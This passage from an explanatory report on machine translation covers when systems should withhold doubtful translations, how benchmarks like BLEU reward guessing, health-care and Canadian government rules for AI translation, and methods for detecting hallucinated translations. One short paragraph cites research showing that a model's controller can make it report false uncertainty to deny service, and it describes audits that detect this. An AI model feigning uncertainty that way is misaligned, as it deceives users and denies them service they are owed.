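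The penalty is Chow's rule in another form. "I don't know" scores 1 point less than a correct answer, and a wrong answer scores 1 + t / (1 − t) = 1 / (1 − t) points less, so A / C is 1 − t. For the discharge sheet's 0.5% threshold, t would be 0.995 and the penalty 199 points.

Some school and university entrance exams deduct points for wrong answers and tell candidates so. Kalai and colleagues want established AI benchmarks to do the same, because they think a few separate hallucination tests can't offset the many that reward guessing. They want each benchmark to state how confident a model must be before answering, since no single level of caution is right for every hidden threshold. When the threshold is stated, one model can do best at any level by answering only when its chance of being right is high enough.

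### Scores for partly right translations

Translations are rarely simply right or wrong, and most measures give partial credit, which adds to the incentive to answer. A guess on an exam question has to be correct to score, but a bad translation can score a little for a few matching words. Even GPT-5.4-mini's worthless translations into Dinka scored slightly above zero on BLEU.

BLEU discourages blanks even when the omitted text would match nothing in the human translations. It measures what share of the words and short phrases in the whole output also appear in those translations, then lowers the score if the output is shorter overall. Suppose a system's output has the right total length, but a tenth of it matches nothing. If the system leaves that tenth blank, the matching share rises by a factor of 1 / 0.9, or about 1.11. But the output is now too short, so the length penalty multiplies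 the score by e^(1 − 1/0.9), or about 0.89. Together, the two effects multiply the score by 0.994, a slight fall. The same happens whatever share the system leaves blank. A blank can raise the score only if the output was already too long, for example because of endless repetition.

Human scoring can have the same effect. If annotators mark a refusal as a "non-translation", the category for output too garbled to mark error by error, the refusal gets the same penalty as complete gibberish. A / C is then 1, so a model can't improve its score by declining to translate.

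A benchmark could give a blank answer a fixed score, say 40 out of 100. A model would then gain by translating only if its expected score were above 40. This would discourage hopeless attempts, but measures based on matching words are poor at detecting dangerous errors. If a translation of "Do not take this medicine with alcohol" leaves out "not", it reverses the advice even though every remaining word is right. A benchmark for medical translation would therefore need a separate, much larger penalty for serious errors.

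Kalai and colleagues concede that their scheme treats large and small errors alike. They also leave out errors that depend on context outside the question. A translator that has to choose between "he" and "she" for the Spanish "Mostró" could be wrong simply because it lacks that context. WildBench, the only one of their ten benchmarks with graded scoring, has a language model rate answers from 1 to 10. Judging by its instructions, they suspect that "I don't know" can score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination, which would still reward guessing.

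Their proof concerns the best strategy for a test-taker and doesn't measure how much benchmarks have changed any real model's behaviour. Scoring explains little of what dedicated translation models do, because they never learn to decline. The argument fits LLM translators better. It would predict the drop in refusals from GPT-4o to OpenAI's newer models, but other changes in training could also explain that drop.

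### The case for answering anyway

Many readers only need a rough idea of a text. Someone who wants to know whether a foreign web page gives train times or concert dates loses little if half the sentences are clumsy. Readers can often check the translation too, for example against the pictures on a menu or the numbers in a timetable. In a conversation, a puzzled look shows that something went wrong, and the speakers can try again. Since 2023, Reddit has automatically translated its content into languages such as French, German and Spanish, with no expert involved. BetaKit's *As Google and Cohere expand multilingual AI offerings* reports that Reddit told investors this had contributed to 44% growth in its user base within a year.

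Users may also know far more about the stakes than the developer does. A diner knows about their own peanut allergy, and a historian skimming old newspapers knows that a specialist will translate the important articles later. Withholding a translation imposes the developer's judgment of the stakes on both of them. Providing the translation with an accurate estimate of its reliability would let them weigh the stakes themselves and decide whether to use it.

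Speakers of small languages would lose the most if systems withheld poor translations. Systems make more errors in these languages, so a single cut-off for all languages would remove many more of their translations. If a tool hid all translations for language pairs with a BLEU score below 10, English speakers could still write to people in French or Swahili, but they could not use any of the systems that Bansal and colleagues scored to write in Dinka, Kanuri or Nigerian Fulfulde.

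These speakers also have fewer alternatives. Suppose a patient needs a discharge sheet in Dinka, and finding a translator would take a week and cost $2,000, counting delay, worry and fees. With C still at $10,000, the threshold is 20% instead of 0.5%. A uniform error limit would ignore this difference and withhold translations from the people who would find them hardest to replace.

In an emergency, no qualified interpreter may be available. In *Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a letter to health-care organisations, the Office for Civil Rights at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gives the example of an ambulance technician who has to treat a patient at once and can't reach an interpreter. The office considers it reasonable to use machine translation while someone finds one. A tool that returned an error message here could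 do more harm than one that got a few words wrong.

People who don't get a translation may also look for one elsewhere. The Logic's *Ottawa rushes to build its own AI translator* reported that Canadian public servants were increasingly using free online translators while demand fell for the official service run by the government's Translation Bureau. Some were pasting in potentially sensitive material, which alarmed the bureau. If users turn to another tool with an error probability of p₂, withholding a translation saves only (p − p₂) × C. If the other tool makes errors just as often, withholding saves nothing and may expose confidential text.

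A company could also abuse abstention. Rabanser shows that someone who controls a model can make it report false uncertainty to deny service, while its overall accuracy stays high. A translation company could use this to drop unprofitable customers or languages and claim it was being cautious. Rabanser's defence combines audits of the model's calibration with cryptographic checks that the company is running the audited model.

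### When people act on the error

Users can usually tell when a translation is nonsense, but they often miss mistakes in fluent text. Even professionals can miss them. Our Languages' *Machine translation and AI in legal translation*, on a Canadian government blog, warns that less experienced translators may trust machine output too readily because it "sounds" legal. In a contract or a court filing, one wrong word can have serious consequences.

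The person who trusts a translation isn't always the one harmed by its mistakes. In October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker in the West Bank posted a photo on Facebook of himself beside a bulldozer, with an Arabic caption that meant "good morning". Facebook's automatic translation turned this into "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. According to *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories*, from the interpreting blog rpstranslations (2026), Israeli police took the post for a threat because attackers had used bulldozers before. They arrested the man, questioned him for several hours and released him when the mistake came to light, and Facebook apologised. Press reports at the time indicated that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the original before the arrest.

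Asking an Arabic speaker would have taken the police minutes. Because of the error, the man spent hours in custody, and an armed arrest can end much worse. C has to include such harm to third parties, which readers tend to leave out when they decide for themselves how much risk to accept.

The blog also describes two American traffic stops. In Kansas in 2017, a state trooper used Google Translate to ask a driver who spoke little English for permission to search his car. The Spanish translation, "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", is closer to "Can I look for the car?" The driver agreed, and the trooper found about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine. A federal court suppressed the evidence because the driver's consent had not been clear enough.

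In Pennsylvania in 2018, a trooper and a Spanish-speaking driver communicated through Google Translate by passing a phone back and forth. The app left some of the driver's longer answers untranslated, and its translation of another included the words "you already see the see a bear for the girl". The trooper carried on and obtained what he took to be consent, although there were professionally translated consent forms in his car. Here too, a court suppressed the evidence, and an appeals court upheld the decision in 2021.

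These cases call for different remedies. The Kansas sentence was grammatical and nearly right, so a tool that withheld only doubtful translations might well have shown it. A ban on using machine translation to ask for permission to search a car would have prevented the mistake, however confident the software was. In Pennsylvania, the trooper continued even though the output was obvious nonsense and a better alternative was within reach, which shows that users don't always stop when they can see that a translation has failed.

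Errors also spread when people or software pass a translation on. NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, ran a multilingual subtitle service based on Google Translate. According to rpstranslations, NHK shut it down in February 2025 after an error involving the name of the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims. Viewers would naturally have taken the subtitles for NHK's official wording. On Reddit, readers can quote a translated post or translate it again, and BetaKit relays a warning that small errors could build up this way. When many people will see a text, C has to cover everyone who might act on the error, so the threshold should be lower than for a private reader.

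These are individual cases from systems in use between 2017 and 2025. They show how mistranslations can do harm, but not how often. Nobody reports the many translations that helped someone or the harm a missing translation caused, so a collection of such stories makes withholding translations look better than it is.

### Rules based on what the text is for

Since software can't see what an error would cost, some authorities set the rule by the purpose of the text instead. The best-known example in health care comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in US health programmes. The rule that HHS issued under it in 2024 covers machine translation. It appears in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. A qualified human translator must review a machine translation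 if any of the following applies:

- the text is critical to the rights, benefits or meaningful access of a person with limited English
- accuracy is essential
- the source contains complex, technical or non-literal language

Discharge instructions would probably meet all three conditions. The regulation makes no exception for translations that the software rates highly reliable, so in effect it sets coverage without review at zero, as in the last row of the table. If C is large enough, this is the right choice until software can reliably identify translations with almost no risk of serious error.

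The 2024 letter from the HHS Office for Civil Rights adds two cases. In an emergency, staff may use a machine translation first, but a qualified translator must check it as soon as practicable. Texts that don't need review can go out unchecked, but patients should be warned that the translation may contain errors. The three levels fit the decision rule well. An emergency makes waiting more harmful and raises the threshold, while a text of little consequence has a low C. The letter gives HHS's reading of the law but is not binding.

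Lawyers still find parts of the framework unclear. Nguyen (2026), in *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services*, points out that many hospital documents probably meet at least one of the conditions, so unreviewed AI translation of them might break the rule. When HHS wrote the rule, it rejected a proposal to require human checks for every machine translation and chose not to require that patients be told when it is used. Seven months later, its letter said that patients should get a warning. Nguyen also notes that the framework does not make clear whether it covers AI tools. This matters for spoken interpreting because a human reviewer can hardly check each sentence before the patient hears it.

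The review requirement was still in force in the summer of 2026. A federal court in Mississippi had struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity in October 2025, in *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, according to LeadingAge's *HHS No Longer Enforcing Prohibition Against Gender Identity Discrimination*. HHS published a notice about the decision on June 2, 2026. IFEBP's *HHS Vacates Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health Programs* (2026) confirms that the other provisions remain in force, and the eCFR still showed the section on machine translation on July 20.

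State laws mostly rely on disclosure. Nguyen describes a Texas law that requires health-care providers to disclose their use of AI, and a California law, AB 3030, that requires a disclaimer on AI communications that no human has reviewed. Another California bill, AB 1242, would go further. The version before the state senate in May 2026 would not count AI without human review as a qualified translator or interpreter. A disclaimer costs much less than a human review, but it protects patients only if they read it and can get a better translation.

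Canada's federal government makes a similar division for its own texts. Its Translation Bureau developed GCtranslate, an English-French AI tool trained on the Bureau's own bilingual documents. The roll-out across the government began on April 30, 2026, and will continue until March 2027, according to the Government of Canada's *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026). Under the government's *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate*, departments should use the tool by default for routine internal translation. A professional translator has to review high-impact texts, such as those for ministers or the public.

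The Translation Bureau's *Using artificial intelligence for translation purposes* gives staff a short test for deciding which texts need a professional. Staff consider whether an error could damage someone's reputation, misinform people, lead to complaints or legal action, endanger health or safety, or violate language rights. If any answer is yes, a professional should review the AI translation or translate the whole text. The test covers the harm an error could do but not how likely an error is. This makes it easy to apply, since an employee who doesn't read French can still tell that a safety notice is important. It also means that employees have to send a sentence for review if it appears in an important document, even if it is simple and unlikely to be mistranslated.

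In November 2026, MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* reported a large number of errors in GCtranslate's first six months. The number of errors alone is a poor measure of the tool's quality because it translates so much text. By June 30, GCtranslate had translated about 380 million words, according to the Translation Bureau's *Data and facts for fiscal year 2025–2026*. Even one error in every 100,000 words would have produced 3,800 errors by then. The number of serious errors matters more, as does how many of those were in texts that went out without a professional's review.

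Such reviews require enough reviewers. *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau* (Morrison, 2026) reports that the bureau plans to shrink by 339 employees over five years through retirements and resignations. The bureau says it needs the cuts to stay financially viable, and a federal union has criticised them. If the cuts make reviews slower or more expensive, A rises, and under the decision rule departments should accept somewhat more risk. However, the notice still requires a professional to review every high-impact text.

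## Estimating confidence from the translating model itself

A tool can apply the decision rule only if it can estimate p, the probability that a translation contains a serious error. The model that wrote the translation can provide an estimate with the least extra computation, since it has already computed a probability for every token. A developer can also measure how much repeated translations differ, trace how far the output depends on the source, or prompt an LLM to state its confidence. Tests on older models show that such signals can catch a translation unrelated to its source but are much worse at finding one wrong word in an otherwise good sentence.

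### Token probabilities and entropy

The simplest signal is the average log-probability of the output tokens. Many systems already compute this length-corrected score during beam search, so it requires no extra computation. It does require access to the token probabilities, which open models and some commercial services provide. A score close to zero means that the model assigned high probabilities to the tokens in its output.

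A low token probability can mean that the model is uncertain about the correct translation, but it can also mean that several continuations are good. *Are Generative Models Underconfident?* (Dinh and Niehues, 2025) illustrates this with Whisper translating Vietnamese speech into English. Whisper gave a high probability to "elephants", which was correct. When it wrote "raccoons" instead of "giraffes", no candidate had a high probability, so a simple cut-off would have caught this mistake while accepting "elephants". But the chosen token also had a low probability where a comma, "like" and "such as" shared most of the total, and all three were reasonable continuations.

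Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability at one position:

H = −Σ P(w) × log₂ P(w)

The sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. The entropy is 0 if one token has all the probability, and log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, if three tokens have a third each. Calculating it exactly requires the whole distribution, but a developer can estimate it from the few top tokens that some commercial services return. Entropy doesn't solve the problem of competing wordings, because three good continuations with a third each give the same entropy as the names of three wrong animals with a third each. It also doesn't depend on which token the model chose.

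Dinh and Niehues propose adding up the probabilities of the leading tokens. Their method sorts the candidates by probability, finds the last sharp drop and treats everything above it as a group of plausible options. If the chosen token is in the group, its score is the group's total. For example, if the options are a comma, "like" and "such as", each with a probability of 0.3, the chosen one's score rises from 0.3 to 0.9. In four tests on English–German text, the correlation with quality rose from 0.13–0.20 to 0.22–0.39. Some of this gain may come from a correction for length, since the new score is an average over tokens and the old one was a plain product. The method also doesn't distinguish good options from bad ones, so three wrong animal names at 0.3 each would each score 0.9 too.

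### Repeated translations and dependence on the source

Another approach is to have the model translate the same sentence several times. If one version mentions raccoons and the next giraffes, at least one is wrong. If they differ only in "like" and "such as", a program that compares meanings should treat them as equivalent. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, measure how far the delivered translation y disagrees with M samples:

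disagreement = (1/M) × Σ (1 − similarity(y, yᵢ))

A separate language model rates how similar the sampled translations are on a scale from 0 to 1. This method works with any commercial service because it needs only the text, but every sample requires another run. It fails when the translation model makes the same mistake each time, for example because it has learned the wrong meaning of a word.

Researchers who can run the model themselves sometimes create the variation with dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network. If they leave it on during translation, each run uses a slightly different network. Some LLMs, including Aya23, have no dropout in their layers, so this method can't be used with them.

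Measuring how much a translation depends on its source is a more direct test for hallucination. The crudest version is pointwise mutual information, log P(y | x) − log P(y), the difference between the translation's log-probability with and without the source. More detailed methods, such as that of Tang and colleagues, estimate how much the source contributed to each output token. These detailed methods need access to the network's internals, which a separate checking program often lacks. Vasileva and Sim, for instance, could not use attention weights, which control how much each source token contributes to the next word, because their commercial checking stage doesn't receive them.

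Many mistakes also depend heavily on the source. A model that writes "irrigated" for "ploughed" has used the source word but translated it incorrectly, so a measure of source dependence is unlikely to flag the error.

### Asking the model how sure it is

An LLM translator can state its confidence in words, and any user can ask for it. In theory, competition between valid wordings doesn't lower this stated confidence, because the model is asked whether "like" is correct, not whether it was likelier than "such as". *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, June 2026) compared such statements with token probability and entropy. It used translations from English into Chinese, Czech, Hindi, Japanese and Russian by two open models from 2024, Aya23 and Llama3-70B. The translations came from the 2024 WMT competition, for which human annotators had marked the errors.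 For each model and language pair, the researchers used 100 translations for tuning and the other 534 for testing.

Five prompts asked the model for confidence estimates. One requested a list of all doubtful passages. The other four asked about one word or token at a time and requested either a number from 0 to 1 or one of six labels from "very uncertain" to "very certain". The prompts did not tell the model that it was judging its own translation.

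The table shows averages over the five language pairs. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of flagged tokens that are wrong and recall is the share of wrong tokens that are flagged. Higher F1 is better. ECE is the expected calibration error, and lower is better.

| Signal | F1, Aya23 | F1, Llama3-70B | ECE, Aya23 | ECE, Llama3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
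| Chance | 0.04 | 0.06 | – | – |
| Token probability | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Entropy | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| List of doubtful passages | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Number for each word | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Label for each word | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Number for each token | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Label for each token | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

Every signal beat chance, but even the best F1 was low. A tool that found half of the wrong tokens and raised nine false alarms for each wrong token it found would score about 0.17. No method was best throughout. Labels for each word had the highest average of any method for Llama3-70B but the lowest for Aya23.

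To compute the calibration error, the researchers sort the tokens into K groups by confidence (ten in this study) and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its tokens that are right:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of tokens in group k and N is the total. Suppose half of the tokens have a confidence of 90% and are right 96% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 60% and are right 90% of the time. The error is 0.5 × 0.06 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.18. The confidence is too low in both groups, and Llama3-70B's signals erred in the same direction.

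A signal can have a low calibration error and still be bad at finding mistakes. Only about one token in twenty was wrong in these translations, so a program that reported 95% confidence for every token would have a calibration error close to zero without finding any mistakes. Entropy came close to this, with the lowest calibration error for both models but an F1 of only 0.13. The AUROC ignores calibration and measures how often a signal rates a random wrong token as more doubtful than a random correct one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking, and the averages in the study lay between 0.53 and 0.62.

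In one of the Russian examples, the model's stated confidence and its token probabilities disagree. The source was the mock-archaic "Plougheth mine feeldes", and the translation means "My fields are being irrigated". When asked, the model was "very certain" about the words for "my fields" and "very uncertain" about the verb, which matched the human annotators' judgments. But the correct word for "my" had a token probability of only 0.09, perhaps because a Russian sentence could also open with the verb. The first piece of the wrong verb had a probability of 0.17, and the remaining pieces were all near 0.9, since few other endings fit once a word has begun. Any cut-off low enough to avoid flagging "my" would also have failed to flag the verb.

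Stated confidence wasn't generally this good. Across the whole test, its average correlations with token probability and entropy were close to zero, ranging from −0.07 to 0.17. Since both kinds of signal beat chance but rarely agree, combining them might work better than using either alone.

The five prompts are harder to compare than the table suggests because they differ in more than the form of the answer. The prompts for numbers included an instruction to mark even understandable phrases that could be more precise or natural, while the prompt for word labels covered major and minor errors. The number prompts also gave 0.2 and 0.8 as examples of low and high confidence, which may be why 97% of Aya23's numbers for words were multiples of 0.2. Both models used only multiples of 0.1, so the numbers were hardly finer than the six labels. Asking about every word also took roughly 6,000 to 13,000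 prompt tokens per translation, compared with at most 210 for the list.

The results are about a model's uncertainty over single words in well-supported languages. They don't show whether a model can judge how well it knows a whole language, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did when it wrote that it had no reliable knowledge of Dinka.

### Wrong words and disagreeing editors

Scores are low for other models too. In *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) tested ten signals that need no human error labels for training, across 12 translation directions and three models (the dedicated translation models mBART-50 and NLLB 3.3B, and Aya23-35B). The next table gives average precision, which summarises precision over all possible cut-offs. For random guessing, it equals the share of the text marked as wrong.

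| Signal | mBART-50 | NLLB 3.3B | Aya23-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Token probability | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Entropy | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Variation of token probability under dropout | 0.47 | 0.26 | – |
| Average spread of attention | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

Output probabilities gave the best signals, and attention was barely better than guessing. Where it was possible, measuring how much a token's probability changed over ten runs with dropout worked best, but it takes a lot of computing. The best of the trained quality estimators, which had learned from human error labels, reached 0.56, 0.33 and 0.16.

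Some of the apparent failure comes from the labels. Six professional editors had corrected the same NLLB translations, and the researchers counted every changed word as an error, though editors also change words as a matter of taste. When Sarti and colleagues used each editor's changes to predict those of the other five, average precision was 0.28, hardly above the 0.26 of the dropout signal. This comparison is a little unfair to the editors, who could only change a word or leave it, while the signal gives each word a graded score. With the best cut-off for each signal, the editors scored higher on F1, 0.41 to 0.34. The signals also correlated better with the number of editors who had changed a word than with any one editor's changes. A tool that marks doubtful words will therefore annoy some users with marks that others would find justified.

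### Catching a wholly detached translation

A translation about the wrong subject is easier to catch and is clearly wrong. In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) trained a small German–English model and had it translate about 1.3 million sentences that were not in its training data. They used several detection methods to pick out suspicious translations and had professional translators check 3,415 of them. About 60% were correct, and 294 were hallucinations. In one, a complaint about the price of bus and underground tickets in Stockholm became "The hotel is located in the centre of Stockholm, close to the train station."

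Average log-probability found more of these hallucinations than any other method that works without a human translation, including some designed for the purpose. Flagging translations when the model's attention rested mostly on the token that ends the source sentence worked badly, and most of the flagged translations were correct. Researchers had widely assumed that this attention pattern meant the model was ignoring the source.

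*Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022) reports AUROC scores on the same data. Average log-probability reached 0.83 for all hallucinations and 0.94 for fully detached ones. Source contribution, the share of the output attributed to the source text, reached 0.85 and 0.99. At a cut-off that caught 90% of the fully detached translations, 67% of those flagged by source contribution were fully detached, compared with 31% for log-probability. But ordinary translation errors got much the same scores as correct translations on both measures, so a signal that detects hallucinations very well can be almost useless for detecting ordinary errors.

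A study of two other dedicated models contradicts part of this. In *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) found that the translation model's probability was no better than guessing at detecting hallucinations for English–Chinese, with an AUROC of 0.50, and worse than guessing for German–English, at 0.38. They tested on TED talks and EU legislation, chosen to differ from the models' main training material. Faithful translations with rare words sometimes had low probabilities, while hallucinations made of common words had high ones. The selection of examples may also matter. Guerreiro and colleagues chose some candidates for their low log-probability, so hallucinations in which the model was confident were less likely to enter their test. Xu and colleagues did not select on probability. A developer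 who relies on the model's probability should therefore check it on the kind of text that users will enter.

Xu and colleagues also found that the source's total credit was slightly higher in hallucinations, not lower, though they triggered the hallucinations by damaging the source and assigned credit with a different method from Dale's study. The pattern of credit was more revealing than the total. When translating "The green witch arrived" into Spanish, a working model draws mainly on "witch" to write "bruja" and on "green" to write "verde". A hallucinating model kept drawing on the same few source tokens for word after word, often those at the start of the sentence. A small classifier trained on these patterns reached an AUROC of 0.91 for German–English and 0.97 for English–Chinese. *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (2026)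 reports the same static pattern in attention weights.

This can be true even though Tang and colleagues found that credit is more scattered in very bad translations, because they looked at the credit for each output word separately. In a good translation, each output word depends on a few source words, but these differ from one output word to the next, so the credit evens out over the whole sentence.

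Detached translations are rare in normal use, so false alarms are a bigger problem there than in a test set full of hallucinations. Xu and colleagues therefore ran their classifier on 10,000 ordinary news sentences and checked the 20 it rated most suspicious, of which nine were real hallucinations.

Guerreiro and colleagues used a cut-off that flags only the lowest-scoring 0.4% of translations. In a sample of 200 flagged translations, 33% were correct, so a tool that withheld everything flagged would lose few good translations and lower its coverage by less than half a percentage point. The tool could also retry these sentences. When the researchers generated ten alternatives with dropout and had a quality estimator choose among them, the share of correct translations rose to 85%. Most of the hallucinations were therefore chance failures on sentences the model could translate.

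### Tests on language models

Evidence on LLM translators mostly concerns overall quality. Vashurin and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 3 7B on French–English and German–English. They measured how much average quality rises when a system rejects the worst-scoring translations, on a scale where 0 is random rejection and 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Signal | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Falcon 3 7B |
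|---|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability | 0.376 | 0.252 | 0.381 |
| Average log-probability per token | 0.563 | 0.686 | 0.589 |
| Average entropy | 0.469 | 0.637 | 0.492 |
| Disagreement among all samples | 0.342 | 0.425 | 0.386 |
| Average log-probability combined with disagreement | 0.617 | 0.745 | 0.648 |

The combined score multiplies the model's uncertainty about the delivered translation by that translation's disagreement with the samples, so it is high only when both are high. It performed best of these signals for all three models, but the simple average came fairly close and needs no extra samples.

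The ranking of these methods varies by model. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (2024) tested Stable LM 2 12B on the same two language pairs and found that total log-probability did better than the average per token. Pointwise mutual information scored only 0.04 and 0.05, hardly better than random rejection. That weak result fits the observation that ordinary errors also depend on the source, though it doesn't rule out finer attribution methods.

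These results suggest that a tool can use such signals to withhold the worst translations, but should be much more careful about marking individual words. Averaging log-probabilities over a whole translation helps identify the worst ones but can hide a few wrong words. Suppose a 40-token translation has an average log-probability of −0.4 per token. If the model invents two of the tokens, at −2 each, the average drops only to −0.48, and many faultless sentences score lower than that. If all 40 tokens are at −2, the translation stands out clearly.

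In well-supported languages, LLMs often make errors that are harder to catch, such as the added mention of North Korea in the sentence about missiles. Detached translations still occur in languages the models barely know. None of these LLM tests covers such a language, so they don't show whether a low probability would have exposed Gemini's Fulfulde translation about inflated death tolls.

The closest evidence comes from dedicated models that translate from Sinhala, a language of Sri Lanka. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026), in *Fact over Fiction*, planted errors in correct English translations and had an NLLB model compute the probability of each sentence. Low probability separated the altered sentences from the intact ones with an AUROC of 0.88. However, the model hadn't produced these errors, and it may well assign higher probability to its own. The researchers also ran a separate error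 detector on the natural output of eight systems. In the strongest systems, the detector's flags correlated only weakly with low probability (−0.10 and −0.13). Either these systems assigned high probability to their errors or the flags were false, and the study had no human labels to determine which.

Developers can train a model so that its probabilities better reflect translation quality. *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs* describes a method that uses about 2,000 English sentences per target language. A model produces 16 translations of each sentence, and a quality estimator scores them. Training then increases the correlation between the translator's log-probabilities and these scores. Afterwards, the average log-probability matched human judgments better than some dedicated quality estimators did.

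The resulting score still only ranks translations, while the decision rule requires the probability of a serious error. To estimate that probability, a developer has to collect human-checked translations and find what share are seriously wrong at each score. The translator also learns from the quality estimator's scores, so it can learn to miss the same errors.

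## Checking a translation with a separate tool

A separate tool checks the finished text, so it works with any translator, including commercial services that don't reveal their probabilities. A tool trained on different data is also less likely to share the translator's mistakes. The checks range from identifying the language of the text, which takes the least computation, to using an LLM to compare the translation with the source, which takes the most.

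### Language identification

A language identifier uses typical letter sequences and words to find the most likely language of a text, usually with a probability. Before translating, a tool can compare that language with the source language the user selected. If the user selected Spanish and entered "Burro e marmellata", the identifier would probably return Italian, and the tool could suggest changing the setting. After translating, the same program can check whether the output is in the requested language. Output in the wrong language was the most common failure of two of the LLMs that Wu and colleagues tested.

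Many language identifiers divide a total probability of one among a fixed list of languages, as a decoder does among its tokens. They can therefore assign a language to random typing, unless the developer sets a minimum probability or adds a category for text in no known language. They also make mistakes on short texts and closely related languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese. Identifiers don't detect mistranslations written in the correct language, such as a fluent Chinese sentence about the wrong subject.

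This check is still useful alongside more elaborate ones. *MSLC25* (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2025) tested how automatic evaluators score unusual output. For 18 Japanese texts to be translated into Chinese, it supplied one version entirely in English and another that mixed English and Chinese. CometKiwi, a widely used evaluator, scored the English version higher for 17 of them. The English had the right meaning, so an evaluator that mainly compares meanings is unlikely to mark it down.

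### Trained quality estimators

Quality estimation (QE) means predicting how good a translation is without a human reference translation. CometKiwi is a multilingual network that developers trained on source texts and their translations to predict the scores people had given those translations. It returns one number per translation. Word-level estimators also mark the words they rate as wrong, and some label each error as major or minor.

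An estimator can be unreliable on output unlike its training examples, and few training examples are complete nonsense. Knowles and colleagues produced very bad translations using versions of a Japanese–Chinese model saved when training had barely begun. The evaluator UvA-MT rated the worst of these translations, which were almost unreadable, about as highly as good competition entries. CometKiwi also had trouble ranking the worst systems.

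The same study paired 40 pieces of Chinese text, from punctuation marks to whole passages, with an empty source, for which the correct translation is also empty. One LLM-based evaluator gave all 40 its lowest score, but two others gave longer texts higher scores, some of which were near the middle of the range for real translations. A developer who wants to catch text that a system invents from silence should therefore add a rule that an empty source requires an empty output.

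Estimators can also miss small but serious errors. *REBEAL* (2026) planted errors in human translations for three language pairs and measured how eight evaluators' scores changed. All eight had trouble with wrong names. Such an error leaves most of the sentence intact, but on a discharge sheet the wrong name could be the medicine's.

### Similarity of meaning

Another check turns the source and the translation into two lists of numbers, called embeddings, and measures how similar they are. LaBSE, a network trained to match sentences with their translations, gives similar embeddings to sentences with the same meaning in different languages. If a and b are the two embeddings, their cosine similarity is

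similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The cosine similarity of two sentence embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. "The green witch arrived" and "Llegó la bruja verde" should score high, while a complaint about bus fares and a sentence about a hotel should score low.

A related check uses a natural language inference model, which estimates how likely one sentence is to follow from another. The program multiplies the probability that the translation follows from the source by the probability that the source follows from the translation. If the translation omits half of the source, the first probability can be 0.95 and the second only 0.1. The product is then 0.095, so this check can catch omissions as well as additions.

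Dale and colleagues compared these checks with the translating model's own signals on the German–English translations that Guerreiro and colleagues had collected. The table gives the AUROC and the precision at a cut-off that catches 90% of the hallucinations in question.

| Signal | AUROC, all hallucinations | Precision, all | AUROC, fully detached | Precision, fully detached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
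| Average log-probability | 0.83 | 14% | 0.94 | 31% |
| Source contribution | 0.85 | 13% | 0.99 | 67% |
| COMET-QE, a trained quality estimator | 0.70 | 14% | 0.66 | 6% |
| LASER embeddings | 0.79 | 14% | 0.91 | 21% |
| LaBSE embeddings | 0.92 | 26% | 0.99 | 70% |
| Inference in both directions | 0.91 | 24% | 0.99 | 60% |

LaBSE and the inference model did best overall. LASER also compares embeddings but did much worse. Dale and colleagues attribute this to training, since LaBSE was trained to rank a correct translation above wrong ones and LASER wasn't. The quality estimator failed because it scored hallucinations much like lesser errors.

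COMET-QE was more useful for choosing a replacement. The researchers took 200 sentences, 55% of which had hallucinated translations, and generated new candidate translations for each. The hallucination rate fell by a factor of 2.5 to 3 whether they used COMET-QE, LaBSE or source contribution to choose among the candidates. An estimator can therefore be good at picking the best of several translations but poor at judging whether any of them is good enough to show.

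These results come from one small model and one language pair. None of the checks reliably separated partly detached translations from correct ones, and LaBSE missed most ordinary errors. Vasileva and Sim point out that LLM output is often only partly detached, which makes it harder to catch. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) extended the work to 18 translation directions, including low-resource languages, and found that conclusions from a single pair largely didn't hold. HAT now allows broader comparisons, and Chatterjee and colleagues used it to test automatic evaluators and LLMs as detectors.

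### Translating back and asking questions

A person who can't read the target language can have a second system translate the text back and compare the result with the original. A program can make this comparison with chrF++ or embeddings. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) used this method to screen a benchmark in 174 languages. NLLB translated the text back into English, and the researchers combined the result with CometKiwi scores and the share of failed translations to look for languages that scored far below the others. This finds the weakest languages in a set, but doesn't show that the rest are good enough.

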